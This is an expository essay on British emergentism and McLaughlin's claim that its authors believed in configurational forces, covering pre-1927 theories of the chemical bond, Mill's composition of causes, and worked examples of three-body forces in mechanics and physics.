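# Configurational forces in British emergentism and the quantum explanation of the chemical bond

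## The dispute between mechanists and vitalists, and what was known about chemical bonds

British emergentism was a philosophical movement whose members held that some wholes, including chemical compounds and living organisms, have powers that do not follow from the laws of their parts. They did not think that such wholes contain a special ingredient. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that an organism consists of parts like those of inorganic nature, and that these parts have at some time existed in an inorganic state. For some eighty years, the movement kept returning to the question of whether a compound or an organism made entirely of ordinary matter can still push its parts in ways that physics does not predict.

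The American philosopher Brian McLaughlin gave British emergentism its name. In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), he argued that its members believed in "configurational forces", fundamental forces that only certain arrangements of particles can exert, and that quantum mechanics removed the reason to believe in them. Hilbert and Sartenaer reply in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* that philosophical criticism ended the movement and that physics played no part. The disagreement depends largely on what people knew about forces and chemical bonds before 1927.

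### Machines, vital agents and the emergentists

Around 1900 there were two established views of why living things behave as they do. Mechanists thought an organism was a machine, a very complicated arrangement of matter, and that ordinary physics and chemistry could explain its growth, movement and self-repair, given enough knowledge of its parts. Vitalists objected that no machine builds itself from an egg or regrows a lost part, and concluded that a non-material agent must direct the organism's matter. The German embryologist Hans Driesch called this agent an entelechy.

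Chemistry had by then left less for such an agent to explain. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler had converted ammonium cyanate, a salt, into urea, a substance that animals excrete, without using a living organism. In his textbook *Theoretical Chemistry*, Nernst (1911) attributed the peculiarities of organic compounds to carbon itself, whose atoms can each form four links and join to one another in a great many ways, and whose compounds tend to react slowly. But the vitalists' better arguments concerned how organisms grow and repair themselves, which a list of their ingredients does not explain.

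The emergentists agreed with the mechanists that an organism contains only matter, and with the vitalists that its behaviour does not follow from the physics and chemistry of lifeless things. They proposed that matter arranged in certain ways obeys new laws that hold only for those arrangements, so no extra agent is necessary. Hilbert and Sartenaer describe this as a self-proclaimed "third way" between reductive materialism, on which everything is reducible to the physics of the parts, and substance dualism, on which the mind is a separate kind of thing. The emergentists applied the idea to chemistry as well as to minds and life. Nobody thought that table salt contains a non-material agent, so if salt has powers that its sodium and chlorine do not account for, the arrangement alone must be responsible.

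McLaughlin counts six main British emergentist authors. The first was Mill, the philosopher and economist, whose *A System of Logic* (1843) distinguished joint causes whose effects add up from joint causes whose effects do not. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain followed with *Logic* (1870). George Henry Lewes, a literary critic who also wrote on physiology, introduced this sense of the word "emergent" in *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875), but it did not catch on for about forty years. Samuel Alexander published *Space, Time, and Deity* in 1920, and the Bristol psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published *Emergent Evolution* in 1923. Morgan's *Emergence* (1921) described evolution as an orderly course of events in which something "genuinely new" appears from time to time.

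The last of the six was C. D. Broad, with *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Broad had gone to Cambridge on a science scholarship, and he combined lecturing with work in a chemical laboratory for the Ministry of Munitions during the First World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad*. He therefore knew the chemistry of his day at first hand.

The list simplifies the history. Alexander and Morgan made larger claims about the world than Mill or Lewes had made. Hilbert and Sartenaer point out that emergentism had followers in many countries, which makes "British" a poor label, as McLaughlin admits. The books also continued after 1925, with Morgan publishing another in 1933.

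### Forces, and what they leave unchanged

In mechanics a force is a push or a pull, something that changes the speed or the direction of a body's motion. Newton's second law connects the two:

F = ma

Here F is the total force on the body, m is its mass and a is its acceleration, the rate at which its velocity changes. Doubling the force doubles the acceleration, and doubling the mass while keeping the force the same halves it. Force is measured in newtons, and one newton accelerates a one-kilogram mass by one metre per second every second.

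Newton's second law does not specify which forces exist. Other laws do, and two of these give the force between a pair of bodies. Under the law of gravitation, any two masses m₁ and m₂ attract each other with a force G m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Under Coulomb's law, two electric charges q₁ and q₂ act on each other with a force k q₁q₂/r², where k is another constant. Opposite charges attract and like charges repel.

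To get from pairs to larger systems one has to add forces, and because a force has a direction as well as a size, the addition is that of vectors, or arrows laid end to end. A pull of 3 newtons to the east and a pull of 4 newtons to the north do not make 7 newtons. They make 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), in a direction between the two. Equal pulls in opposite directions cancel. For three charged particles the total force on particle 1 is

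F₁ = F₁₂ + F₁₃

where F₁₂ is the force that particle 2 would exert on it if particle 3 were absent, and F₁₃ the force from particle 3 if particle 2 were absent. With this rule an astronomer can work out the motion of many planets from a law about two bodies.

Two quantities stay constant through all such motion. One is momentum, which is mass times velocity. When two bodies push or pull on each other, the forces on them are equal and opposite, so one body gains whatever momentum the other loses. This holds for every pair of bodies in a system, so the system's total momentum cannot change unless something outside acts on it.

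The other quantity is energy. A moving body has kinetic energy, ½mv², where v is its speed, and bodies that attract or repel each other also have potential energy, which depends on their positions. As a stone falls, potential energy becomes kinetic energy. For gravity and the attraction between charges at rest, the force equals the rate at which the potential energy U decreases with distance r, F = −dU/dr. In both cases, the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays the same.

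Two atoms that bond have less energy joined than apart. They release the difference when they combine, mostly as heat, and separating them takes the same amount of energy. Chemists can measure that heat, so they can test a theory of the bond quantitatively.

### Atoms, compounds and valency

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus with a positive electric charge, and around it much lighter particles with negative charge, the electrons. In a neutral atom the charges balance. The number of electrons in the neutral atom, as Bohr explained in his Nobel lecture of 1922, equals the atomic number, the element's position in the periodic table. (The periodic table sets out the elements in order so that those with similar chemical behaviour fall into groups.)

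A compound is a substance in which atoms of different elements have joined in fixed proportions. Its smallest unit is usually a molecule. Two atoms of the same element can also form a molecule, as in hydrogen gas, H₂. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which standardises chemical terms, defines two atoms as bonded when the forces between them produce an aggregate stable enough for a chemist to treat it conveniently as a distinct molecular species (quoted in Constable and Housecroft, 2020, *Chemical Bonding*). The definition does not specify what kind of forces these are.

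Compounds often bear little resemblance to the elements that form them. Sodium is a soft metal that reacts violently with water, and chlorine is a poisonous gas, but together they form table salt. Nernst, who was not an emergentist, wrote that when a metal reacts with a non-metal the result is "something entirely new and peculiar". A compound's properties also depend on how its atoms are arranged. Ammonium cyanate and urea contain the same atoms in the same numbers but are different substances. From such pairs, called isomers, Nernst inferred that forces between the atoms must fix their positions in the molecule. Otherwise, a given set of atoms could make only one substance, much as given amounts of water and alcohol make only one mixture.

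An element's valency is the number of hydrogen atoms that one of its atoms can bind or replace, and chemists used it to count bonds. Hydrogen has a valency of one, oxygen two (water, H₂O), nitrogen commonly three (ammonia, NH₃) and carbon four (methane, CH₄). In 1858 Archibald Couper and August Kekulé independently made carbon's four bonds the basis of organic chemistry. Using that rule and drawing bonds as dashes, chemists worked out the structures of an enormous number of compounds.

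Some compounds were hard to fit into the valency scheme. Indium forms three different chlorides, each of which can exist as a gas, and many salts take water into their crystals although their valencies are already used up. Still, the scheme worked remarkably well "without framing any definite conception of the nature of chemical affinity", as Nernst put it.

### The bond before 1927

Electricity was the obvious candidate for the binding force. In the early nineteenth century the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius proposed that compounds hold together because one part is electrically positive and the other negative. This explains salt reasonably well, but not hydrogen gas, whose molecule consists of two identical atoms, with no reason for either to be the positive one. The theory also had trouble explaining carbon, which bonds firmly both to hydrogen, which Berzelius classed as positive,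 and to chlorine, which he classed as negative.

A century later the difficulty remained. Nernst wrote that chemists knew almost nothing definite about the forces that bind atoms in a molecule, though he could list some properties these forces should have. They should weaken very quickly with distance, vary greatly from element to element, and also act between atoms of the same element. To explain valency, many chemists also supposed that an atom attracts others only in certain directions, one for hydrogen and four for carbon. Gravity and the electrical attraction of a point charge, by contrast, act equally in all directions.

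Nernst therefore distinguished two kinds of chemical force. Polar forces, which he took to be electrical, hold salts together. Non-polar forces bind two hydrogen atoms or two nitrogen atoms, and he thought electrons played no part in them. He allowed that electrical forces might turn out to be "in the background" there too, but for the present chemists had to treat the two kinds as distinct. In *Verwandtschaftslehre und Thermochemie*, a German survey of the same field, he said that "we are in the dark" about the non-polar forces. He ruled out gravity and guessed that they were related to whatever makes crystals cohere. He explained this ignorance by noting that nobody could make measurements on single atoms, and that a chemical experiment shows only the average behaviour of huge numbers of them.

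The next important idea came from the chemist Lewis (1916), who proposed in *The Atom and the Molecule* that a bond is a pair of electrons shared by two atoms. This covered both hydrogen gas and organic compounds, and chemists adopted it quickly. But it only described where the electrons are. Electrons repel one another, and Lewis could not explain why sharing two of them should pull atoms together; he even wondered whether Coulomb's law fails at very short distances. *Majorana, Pauling and the quantum theory of the chemical bond* (2013) likewise notes that his theory did not explain the nature of the forces between like atoms.

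The Danish physicist Niels Bohr published his quantum theory of the atom in 1913, with electrons moving in fixed orbits around the nucleus, and he meant it to cover molecules too. *Niels Bohr between physics and chemistry* (Kragh, 2013) follows the attempt in detail. Bohr pictured the hydrogen molecule as two nuclei with a ring of two electrons circling between them, and calculated that its formation should release 251 kilojoules per mole (about 6 × 10²³ molecules). The American chemist Irving Langmuir then measured 318. A better value for one of his constants raised Bohr's result to 264, but Langmuir's final figure was 351, which the theory could not match. In 1919 Bohr applied the same method to a molecule of three hydrogen atoms and concluded that it probably exists and that its positively charged version would be unstable, although J. J. Thomson had already detected the charged version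 in 1913.

Bohr had more success with single atoms. In lectures between 1921 and 1923, including his Nobel lecture of 11 December 1922, he explained the periodic table by how electrons fill successive shells, so that elements with similar outer electrons behave alike chemically. His scheme implied that the undiscovered element 72 would resemble zirconium, and in 1923 researchers at his institute in Copenhagen found the element and named it hafnium.

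According to Kragh, Bohr based all this on general physical principles and a great deal of chemical evidence, not on long unpublished calculations, as many readers assumed. He had worked this way from the start. In 1913 his calculation for lithium favoured three electrons in a single ring, but he chose two inner electrons and one outer because lithium behaves chemically as if it had one electron to spare. By the time of the Nobel lecture he had also stopped speculating about molecules. He could connect an element's chemical character with its outer electrons, but he had no theory of what happens when the outer electrons of two atoms meet.

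*Chemists Without Knowing It?* (Kragh, 2022) quotes a 1921 address in which the physical chemist Richard Tolman spoke of his colleagues' "extreme hostility to the physicists, with their absurd atom". Most of them preferred Lewis and Langmuir's model, in which electrons stayed still at the corners of a cube. Physicists regarded that as nonsense because their theory did not allow an electron to stay still. But their own theory failed even for the hydrogen molecule, and for the simpler case of two hydrogen nuclei sharing one electron. This was still the situation when Broad published his book in 1925. Two years later, the German physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate the bond in hydrogen.

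## Effects that are not the sum of their causes, from Mill to Lloyd Morgan

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, Mill asked when someone who knows what each of two causes does alone can work out, without an experiment, what the two will do together. He answered that they can when the law for each cause acting alone still gives that cause's share of the joint effect. He thought this holds throughout mechanics and fails in most of chemistry.

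### Mill's two kinds of joint causation

His example of the mechanical kind is a body that one force drives north while another drives it east. In a given time it moves as far north as the first force alone would have taken it, and as far east as the second would have. It ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill gave the name Composition of Causes to the general principle that a joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. The principle also covers effects that oppose each other. If a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it at the same rate, the level stays the same, even though each moves as much water as it would have alone.

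Chemical causes behave differently. "Not a trace of the properties of hydrogen or of oxygen is observable" in water, Mill wrote, and sugar of lead does not taste like a mixture of the acetic acid and lead that form it. McLaughlin illustrates the chemical mode with methane, the main component of natural gas, burning in oxygen:

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

Methane alone does not burn, and neither does oxygen, so they have no separate effects that could add up to carbon dioxide and water. Some quantities, such as mass, still add. Sixteen grams of methane and 64 of oxygen make 44 grams of carbon dioxide and 36 of water, so the total is 80 grams before and after. Mill used weight to make the same point, and held that every object follows the Composition of Causes in some respects.

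Mill called a law "heteropathic" if it links joint causes to an effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. McLaughlin calls the additive laws "homopathic" and credits this word to Mill too, although it does not appear in Mill's chapter. The law that a compound weighs as much as its elements is homopathic, and the law that hydrogen and oxygen form a liquid that puts out fires is heteropathic.

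Mill gave more than one account of what happens to the older laws when a heteropathic law takes effect. In chemistry, he said, most of the regularities that the causes followed separately "cease altogether" when they combine. But the materials of a plant or an animal keep their mechanical and chemical properties and acquire vital ones "in addition", and they still obey the older laws except where the new laws counteract them. McLaughlin reconciles the two accounts by appealing to the wording of the older laws. Some include the proviso that a substance will behave in a certain way only if nothing counteracts it. When something does, the law doesn't apply, so it isn't broken. The law of gravity has no such proviso, so it continues to hold and the new effects are added to the old ones. A living tree, for example, still weighs as much as the matter it is made of. On this interpretation, physics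 is true of living things but incomplete.

Mill thought that chemistry and physiology could become more than lists of unconnected facts. Heteropathic laws can combine additively, so many facts about organisms might follow from a few simple laws of life, even if those laws never follow from the laws of the ingredients. He thought this partly explained why there are separate sciences. He also noticed that chemists could already predict some things about compounds they had not yet made. According to a rule of the French chemist Berthollet, for example, two dissolved salts exchange their parts whenever the exchange yields an insoluble compound. Mill inferred from such cases that some heteropathic laws derive from the laws of the separate substances "according to a fixed principle", and that chemistry might one day become deductive, an optimism that later emergentists seldom shared.

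Histories of emergentism usually begin with Mill, but Melamedoff argues in *Shepherd's Metaphysics of Emergence* that the philosopher Mary Shepherd had a theory of the same kind in 1824, nearly twenty years earlier. Shepherd thought that every cause is a mixture of objects, and that every effect is "a new nature" with qualities the objects lacked when separate. Mill, by contrast, thought that new laws arise only in special cases. Neither he nor the writers who followed him cited her.

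### From Bain's collocations to Lloyd Morgan's levels

Bain accepted Mill's distinction in his *Logic* and connected it with the then-new principle of the conservation of energy. He discussed collocations, or arrangements of things, such as fuel, air and a spark. In a passage that McLaughlin quotes, he wrote that some causes only complete the arrangement "for bringing a prime mover into action, or that release a potential force". The effects of such causes do not follow the rule of addition. Bain argued that this is consistent with the conservation of energy, because the energy can be present in potential form until the right arrangement occurs. Mill warmly approved of this discussion in later editions of his book.

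In *Resultants and Emergents*, Lewes contrasted his new word "emergent" with "resultant", which he used for an effect that is the sum or difference of what its causes would do separately. He called a planet's orbit a resultant because it combines a motion along the tangent with a motion towards the sun. An emergent "cannot be reduced either to their sum or their difference". Lewes thought emergents arise when unlike things act together. For example, adding heat to heat only produces more heat, but adding it to different substances expands one, melts another and decomposes a third.

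Lewes expected the list of emergents to get shorter. He thought scientists might some day find a mathematical formula for the hidden process by which the gases become water, and "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". He also said that, strictly speaking, every real effect is an emergent, since nobody knows all the factors accurately enough to trace how each one operates. If so, to call water emergent is mostly to say that chemists do not yet know how the gases produce it.

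Alexander's doctrine, forty-five years later, was more ambitious. Alexander (1920), in *The Order of Qualities*, described things as "complexes of pure events or motions" of varying complexity. When the motions at one level form a certain pattern, the pattern has a new quality, such as life, and whatever has that quality follows its own laws. The existence of the new quality "admits no explanation", and an investigator has to accept it with "natural piety", a phrase from Wordsworth. Symons (2018), in *Brute Facts about Emergence*, points out that Alexander reached this position reluctantly. He admitted to a "horror" of ideas that one has to take as ultimate, but he thought the evidence of the sciences compelled him to accept some.

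Morgan took his terminology from Lewes and the idea of natural piety from Alexander. He wrote that when carbon combines with sulphur, a chemist can predict the compound's weight in advance but not several of its other properties. After seeing the compound once, the chemist can predict those properties in the next sample. The effects of a new kind of relation between things are therefore unpredictable only before it first occurs, because until then there is nothing to learn them from.

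Morgan's more important claim was that the new relations change the course of events at lower levels. He distinguished three levels, matter, life and mind. Each higher level involves the ones beneath it, so there is no mind without life and no life without a physical basis. But he thought the lower levels also depend on the higher ones, because physical events in an organism run a different course than they would without life. Morgan called a relation "effective" if its presence changes the "go of events" in this way. "Strike out life and the course of events drops down to the physical level", he wrote. Philosophers now call such an influence of a whole on its parts downward causation, and McLaughlin finds it "clearly and forcefully articulated" in Morgan. Mill claimed much less in his remarks about the taste of sugar of lead.

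### Additive forces with non-additive effects

Effects that are not the sum of their causes are easy to find. Mill himself imagined an object that expands when given one quantity of heat, melts when given twice as much and decomposes when given three times as much. Similarly, tripling the usual dose of a medicine may poison a patient instead of tripling the benefit. Ordinary chemistry can explain this without a new force, because the body can break down many drugs only at a limited rate, and the surplus accumulates and does harm.

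The same thing happens in mechanics, where forces certainly add. Take a body of 2 kilograms at rest. A push to the north would by itself give it a speed of 3 metres per second, and a push to the east would give it 4. Together they give it 5, by the rule for adding arrows. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², would be 9 joules after the first push alone and 16 after the second alone, and it is 25 after both, which is the exact sum. Now suppose that both pushes are to the north and act at the same time. The speed is 7 metres per second and the energy is 49 joules:

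½ × 2 × (3 + 4)² = 49, whereas ½ × 2 × 3² + ½ × 2 × 4² = 25

The velocities still add but the energies do not, because each push now acts on a body that the other is also speeding up, so it acts over a longer distance and transfers more energy. Whether "the effect" is the sum of the separate effects therefore depends on which quantity one measures.

Even the position of a body can fail Mill's test. His north-and-east body ends up where the two forces would have taken it in turn only because he assumed that the forces stay the same wherever it goes. But gravity varies with distance, so when Jupiter pulls the Earth slightly off the path it would follow around the sun alone, the sun's pull on the Earth also changes slightly. Adding the movement that Jupiter alone would cause to the movement that the sun alone would cause therefore gives the wrong answer. Astronomers have to add the forces at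 each moment and recalculate them as the bodies move. Read strictly, Mill's definition makes the Earth's path a heteropathic effect, even though every force in the calculation acts between a pair of bodies.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a more extreme case. Its equations are non-linear, so the gravitational field of two bodies is not the sum of the fields each would have alone. McLaughlin notes that their combined effect on a third body is therefore emergent in Lewes and Morgan's sense. But general relativity treats gravity as a feature of the geometry of space and time rather than a force, so no force, new or old, explains this effect.

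McLaughlin accordingly grants that the emergentists were right about emergence in this sense, and that chemical reactions typically show it. Burning methane is still not the sum of two separate effects, as it was not in 1843. Showing that a new force is at work would require evidence that the atoms move in ways that the known forces between their parts, correctly combined, do not produce. Neither Mill nor Morgan had that evidence. They knew that chemists could not predict most compounds from their elements, but a calculation too hard for anyone to do would explain that failure just as well as a new force would.

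### Whether these authors meant forces

None of these emergentists used the phrase "configurational force", but McLaughlin attributes the idea to them by an argument about motion. Atoms have to move for a chemical reaction to rearrange them. If the laws of reactions do not follow from the laws of the separate substances, certain arrangements of matter affect motion in ways that the simpler laws leave out. In mechanics, something that affects motion in this way exerts a force. The argument works only for laws about motion, so it does not cover the tastes and colours in Mill's chapter. It also assumes that the laws really are independent, and that chemists have not merely failed to find the connection.

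McLaughlin is open about the reconstruction involved. He calls his account "idealized" and says that he largely ignores the emergentists' disagreements. He admits that he was tempted to say only that these views occurred to him while reading their books, though he thinks he can show that the texts contain them. It matters whether they do, because evidence against special forces is not evidence against an emergentist who never believed in them. Hilbert and Sartenaer observe that McLaughlin's history of the movement presupposes his definition of it.

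The texts support McLaughlin best in Morgan's case, although Morgan avoided the word "force". He complained that readers who hear of the force of cohesion imagine an agent that makes things stick together. Physicists, in his view, mean only that a certain change occurs when certain things stand in certain relations. McLaughlin takes Morgan to accept chemical and vital forces in the physicists' sense. This seems right, since Morgan's "effective" relations change the course of physical events. Morgan rejected any chemical force that is "in some sense extra-natural", but a force that belongs to an arrangement of ordinary matter would not be extra-natural.

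Bain is a less certain case than McLaughlin suggests. According to McLaughlin, Bain held that certain collocations bring into action new forces of nature, which no simpler collocation exerts. This would state the doctrine almost perfectly, but it is McLaughlin's paraphrase. The sentence he quotes from Bain is about releasing a potential force, which a miller also does by opening a sluice gate. The small effort of lifting the gate is out of proportion to the work the water then does, yet the water drives the wheel by its weight alone. Bain may well have meant that new forces appear, but his sentence does not require that reading.

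Mill did speak of a chemical force. In a late edition of the *Logic* he wrote that a bonfire needs fuel, air and a spark, which are collocations, and also chemical action, "which is a force". But he warned that to speak of forces is only to speak of the motions that arrangements of objects would produce. It is also unclear whether his chemical force belongs to arrangements in McLaughlin's sense. Mill died before anyone had discovered the electron, and for all he knew the atoms of an element had no parts, in which case a force between two atoms would have been a force between a pair of elementary particles. A force peculiar to atoms would count as configurational only because atoms turned out to consist of smaller particles. Mill also hoped that chemists would derive heteropathic laws from the laws of the elements, which fits badly with the idea that heteropathic laws describe fundamental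 forces.

Lewes fits the idea of configurational forces worst of all. He called it "illusory" to fill the gap in our knowledge of how water forms with the word "power", and was waiting for a formula to fill it instead.

Even McLaughlin hesitates about Alexander, because he finds passages that seem to conflict. He tentatively takes Alexander to mean that certain configurations have powers that no law about their elements implies. Gillett (2006), in *Samuel Alexander's Emergentism*, thinks this reading is mistaken. Alexander wrote that an emergent quality is new and also "expressible without residue" in terms of the processes from which it emerges. McLaughlin's quotation stops at the sentence just before this one. Alexander also said of a mental process and the corresponding brain process that "they are not two but one". Gillett concludes that Alexander was a physicalist, someone who thinks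 that all qualities are physical qualities or combinations of them.

According to Gillett, other readers set these statements aside because they seem inconsistent with Alexander's insistence that higher qualities make a difference to what happens. If being alive simply is a pattern of chemical processes, those processes would seem to cause everything that happens in the organism. On Gillett's interpretation, Alexander avoided the problem by holding that what a particle can do depends partly on the pattern to which it belongs. A particle in a living body has powers that it would lack elsewhere, but the body does not exert an additional force on it. This is a real difference from McLaughlin's view, but it would be hard to detect in a laboratory because, on both views, the particle moves in a way that no law about simpler systems would predict.

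McLaughlin reports that Alexander was prepared to say the chemical elements have no emergent qualities if the laws governing electrons could explain how the elements behave. Symons likewise finds both Alexander and Broad willing to let scientific progress explain away differences that seemed ultimate. A successful theory of the chemical bond would therefore have deprived Alexander of his chemical examples of emergence, even if he had never believed in a chemical force.

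## What a configurational force is, and why Newtonian mechanics allows it

The idea of a configurational force is definite enough to test against mechanics, whatever each emergentist had in mind. McLaughlin requires that the force be fundamental, that particles exert it only when they are in a certain arrangement, and that no two particles of any kind can exert it by themselves. He contrasts such forces with particle-pair forces, such as gravity and electrical attraction, which two particles can exert on each other with nothing else around.

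### The parts of the definition

A force is fundamental if its law does not follow from other laws. Friction is not fundamental, since a block sliding along a table slows only because the atoms of the two surfaces attract and repel one another electrically. Strong emergence is the view that a whole depends on its parts yet has at least one causal power that they and their arrangement do not supply. McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that strong emergence needs fundamental laws. If the law linking the parts to the new power held because of physical laws and conditions, the power would also be a consequence of physics. In her doctoral thesis, *Physicalism, Emergentism, and Fundamental Forces* (2001), the philosopher Jessica Wilson likewise defined emergentism as the view that some causal powers depend on a fundamental force different from any physical one.

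The second condition is that only certain arrangements of particles exert the force. Ordinary forces can also be limited, but by the kind of particle. Electrons, for instance, do not exert the strong nuclear force, and physicists once thought that many objects had no electric charge and so exerted no electrical force. A configurational force depends on where the particles are, so the same particles would exert it in one arrangement but not in another.

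Lastly, no pair of particles exerts a configurational force. The condition concerns pairs because two particles are the smallest group in which one can act on another, and Newtonian physicists calculate the forces in every larger group from the forces between pairs. Taken literally, the condition arguably allows a force that any three particles exert on one another, in a gas as well as in a living cell. Physicists could study that force in groups of three and then calculate its effects in anything larger. The emergentists believed in forces that first appear in particular compounds or in organisms, so the discovery of a configurational force would not by itself prove them right about chemistry or life.

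### Three particles in a triangle

Suppose that three identical particles sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A physicist has already measured each pair alone at this distance and found an attraction of 2, in some unit of force. In the triangle, each particle therefore feels two pulls of 2, one along each of the sides that meet at its corner. Each pull makes an angle of 30° with the line to the centre. The sideways parts cancel, and the parts towards the centre add:

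2 × 2 × cos 30° = 3.46

The physicist now measures the force on each particle in the triangle and finds 4.00. The vector sum of the pair forces accounts for all but 0.54 of this.

Several ordinary explanations for the residue need to be ruled out first. The particles may be slightly closer together than they were in the pair measurements, or something outside the triangle may be pushing them inwards. They may be moving, in which case charged particles also exert magnetic forces. If the residue does come from the three particles together, it should shrink to nothing as one of them moves away, and the other two should go back to attracting each other with a force of 2.

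A more serious possibility is that the particles have parts. Bringing a third particle near might then distort the other two and shift the charges inside them, and the pair forces between those charges might add up to exactly 4.00. The residue would be real, but it would result from treating each particle as a point. To rule this out, the physicist has to know what the particles consist of and redo the calculation at that level. Even then, the verdict "fundamental" is provisional, since there may be a derivation that nobody has found.

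The measurement also does not show that there is a separate force of 0.54. If each pair attracted with a force of 2.31 instead of 2 whenever the third particle was present, vector addition would give 4.00 with nothing left over. *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces* (Wilson 2009) argues that when several causes act together, only the resultant force exists, because counting the components as well would give the same motion too many causes. If this is right, the only force on each particle is the resultant of 4.00, and the triangle contains neither a force of 0.54 nor any forces of 2.

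We can still keep the idea of a configurational force, but we have to state it in terms of laws. On any of these descriptions, the law for the force on a particle has to include the positions of both the others together, and it does not follow from the laws for pairs. McLaughlin allows for such a restatement when he says that we could replace talk of forces with talk of the properties that influence motion.

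### Energy, momentum and prediction

McLaughlin argues that an additional force of this kind need not break the laws of mechanics. Newton's second law does not specify which forces exist, so one includes the extra 0.54 in the total. McLaughlin quotes *Scientific Thought* (1923), where Broad left the causes of motion to what he called special laws.

McLaughlin argues for the conservation of energy and momentum in general terms, but an explicit example makes the matter easier to check. Let r₁₂ be the distance between particles 1 and 2, and so on, and let the potential energy of the three particles be

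U = u(r₁₂) + u(r₁₃) + u(r₂₃) + W

W = −A e^(−(r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃)/b)

Here u is the ordinary energy of a pair, and A and b are positive constants. The extra term W depends on the perimeter of the triangle. It is not a sum of pair terms, because the effect of moving particles 1 and 2 apart fades to zero as particle 3 moves away, whereas in such a sum it would be the same wherever particle 3 was. Two particles on their own therefore have only the energy u, so no experiment on pairs would reveal W.

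Moving particle 1 away from particle 2 lengthens the perimeter and raises W. The extra term therefore pulls the two together, with a strength of

f = (A/b) e^(−(r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃)/b)

and it does the same for the other two sides. In the equilateral triangle, a value of 0.31 for f produces the residue of 0.54.

Total momentum is conserved because W pulls particle 1 towards particle 2 as hard as it pulls particle 2 towards particle 1, and likewise along the other two sides of the triangle, so the six pulls cancel. This holds for any extra energy that depends only on the distances between the particles. Shifting the whole triangle in any direction leaves those distances unchanged, so the energy stays the same and there is no net force in that direction.

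For energy, let F₁ be the total force on particle 1 and v₁ its velocity. The kinetic energy K of the three particles grows at the rate

dK/dt = F₁·v₁ + F₂·v₂ + F₃·v₃

where the dot means that only the part of the force along the direction of motion counts. Each force is minus the rate at which U changes as that particle moves, so U falls at exactly the same rate:

dU/dt = −(F₁·v₁ + F₂·v₂ + F₃·v₃)

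The sum K + U is therefore constant. This derivation does not assume that U is a sum of pair terms. If the side of the triangle is the unit of length and b is 3, W is −0.93 in the triangle and zero when one particle is far away. As the third particle arrives, the three gain 0.93 more kinetic energy than the pair terms would give them, and removing it takes the same extra 0.93. This is how Bain reconciled such effects with the conservation of energy.

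A configurational force could still break the conservation laws, for instance if A changed with time, but a pair force whose strength changed with time would break them too. McLaughlin extends the argument to relativity, where mass counts as a form of energy. Atoms lose a little mass when they bond, because they give off energy. McLaughlin writes that they gain a little, but his argument needs only that the changes in mass and energy compensate for each other.

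A configurational force also does not make the future unpredictable in principle. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force and every particle's position and velocity, and calculates the whole future from them. If it knew only the pair laws, it would correctly predict the motion of every isolated pair but not of the triangle. For particles of mass 1, it would predict an acceleration of 3.46, while the actual acceleration would be 4.00. Adding W to its laws would correct the error.

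Spurrett, in *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics*, attributes the general point to the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, who argued that a law such as the conservation of mass-energy restricts what can happen without determining what will. Energy and momentum are conserved whether the triangle starts to close at 3.46 or at 4.00. An emergentist can therefore accept that the laws of physics hold everywhere, including inside organisms, and still deny that they determine everything that particles do.

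Whether W would be a law of physics depends on how "physics" is defined, and McLaughlin sees no need to argue over the word. If physics covers only properties found at every level of complexity, such as mass and charge, then a force peculiar to certain compounds belongs to mechanics but not to physics. If all of mechanics is physics by definition, then some fundamental laws of physics would be about particular chemical or living structures. The emergentists could have accepted either description.

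Quantum mechanics also allows configurational forces. W would be an extra term in the Hamiltonian, the operator that represents a system's kinetic and interaction energies, but the Hamiltonians that chemists use for molecules contain no such term.

### Forces that fail to add up but are not new

The requirement that a configurational force be fundamental excludes many real forces that meet the other conditions. McLaughlin mentions van der Waals forces, London forces and dipole-dipole forces. None of these can act between two elementary particles, but they are not fundamental, because they are all electromagnetic in origin.

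A simple case shows how electrical forces that add perfectly can produce an energy that does not. An atom in an electric field stretches slightly, with its electrons shifting one way and its nucleus the other, and it becomes a dipole, an object with a positive and a negative end. This lowers its energy by ½αE², where E is the strength of the field and α measures how easily the atom stretches. Now put two charges near the atom, with fields E₁ and E₂. The fields add, but the energy depends on the square of their sum:

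−½α(E₁ + E₂)² = −½αE₁² − ½αE₂² − αE₁·E₂

The last term depends on the positions of both charges relative to the atom, and it vanishes if either charge is absent. If two equal charges sit on opposite sides of the atom at the same distance, their fields cancel and neither attracts it, although each would alone. The term comes entirely from Coulomb's law, applied to the atom's electrons and nucleus, but someone who treated the atom as a point would find a three-body force.

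London forces are less obvious because they act between neutral atoms, with no outside charge to stretch either one. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals had to assume that the molecules of a gas attract one another weakly, since gases would otherwise not behave as they do. Fritz London explained the attraction between atoms such as those of argon in 1930. The electrons in an atom are not always evenly distributed around the nucleus, so at any moment the atom has a small dipole. The field of that dipole weakens with the cube of the distance r, and it stretches a second atom in proportion. The second atom's dipole then acts back on the first across the same distance, which brings in another factor of 1/r³. The result is an energy of

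−C/r⁶

where C is a constant that depends on the atoms. Doubling the distance reduces this energy to a sixty-fourth.

With three atoms, a further effect appears. A dipole in atom 1 induces one in atom 2, which induces one in atom 3, which acts back on atom 1. Each step contributes the inverse cube of a different distance. In 1943 the physicists B. M. Axilrod and Edward Teller worked out the resulting energy:

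E = ν (1 + 3 cos γ₁ cos γ₂ cos γ₃) / (r₁₂ r₂₃ r₁₃)³

The γs are the angles of the triangle the atoms form, and ν is a positive constant for atoms of a given kind. In an equilateral triangle every cosine is ½, so the bracket equals 1.375 and the energy is positive, which slightly weakens the attraction between the atoms. When the atoms lie in a straight line, the angles are 0°, 0° and 180°, the bracket equals −2, and the attraction becomes slightly stronger.

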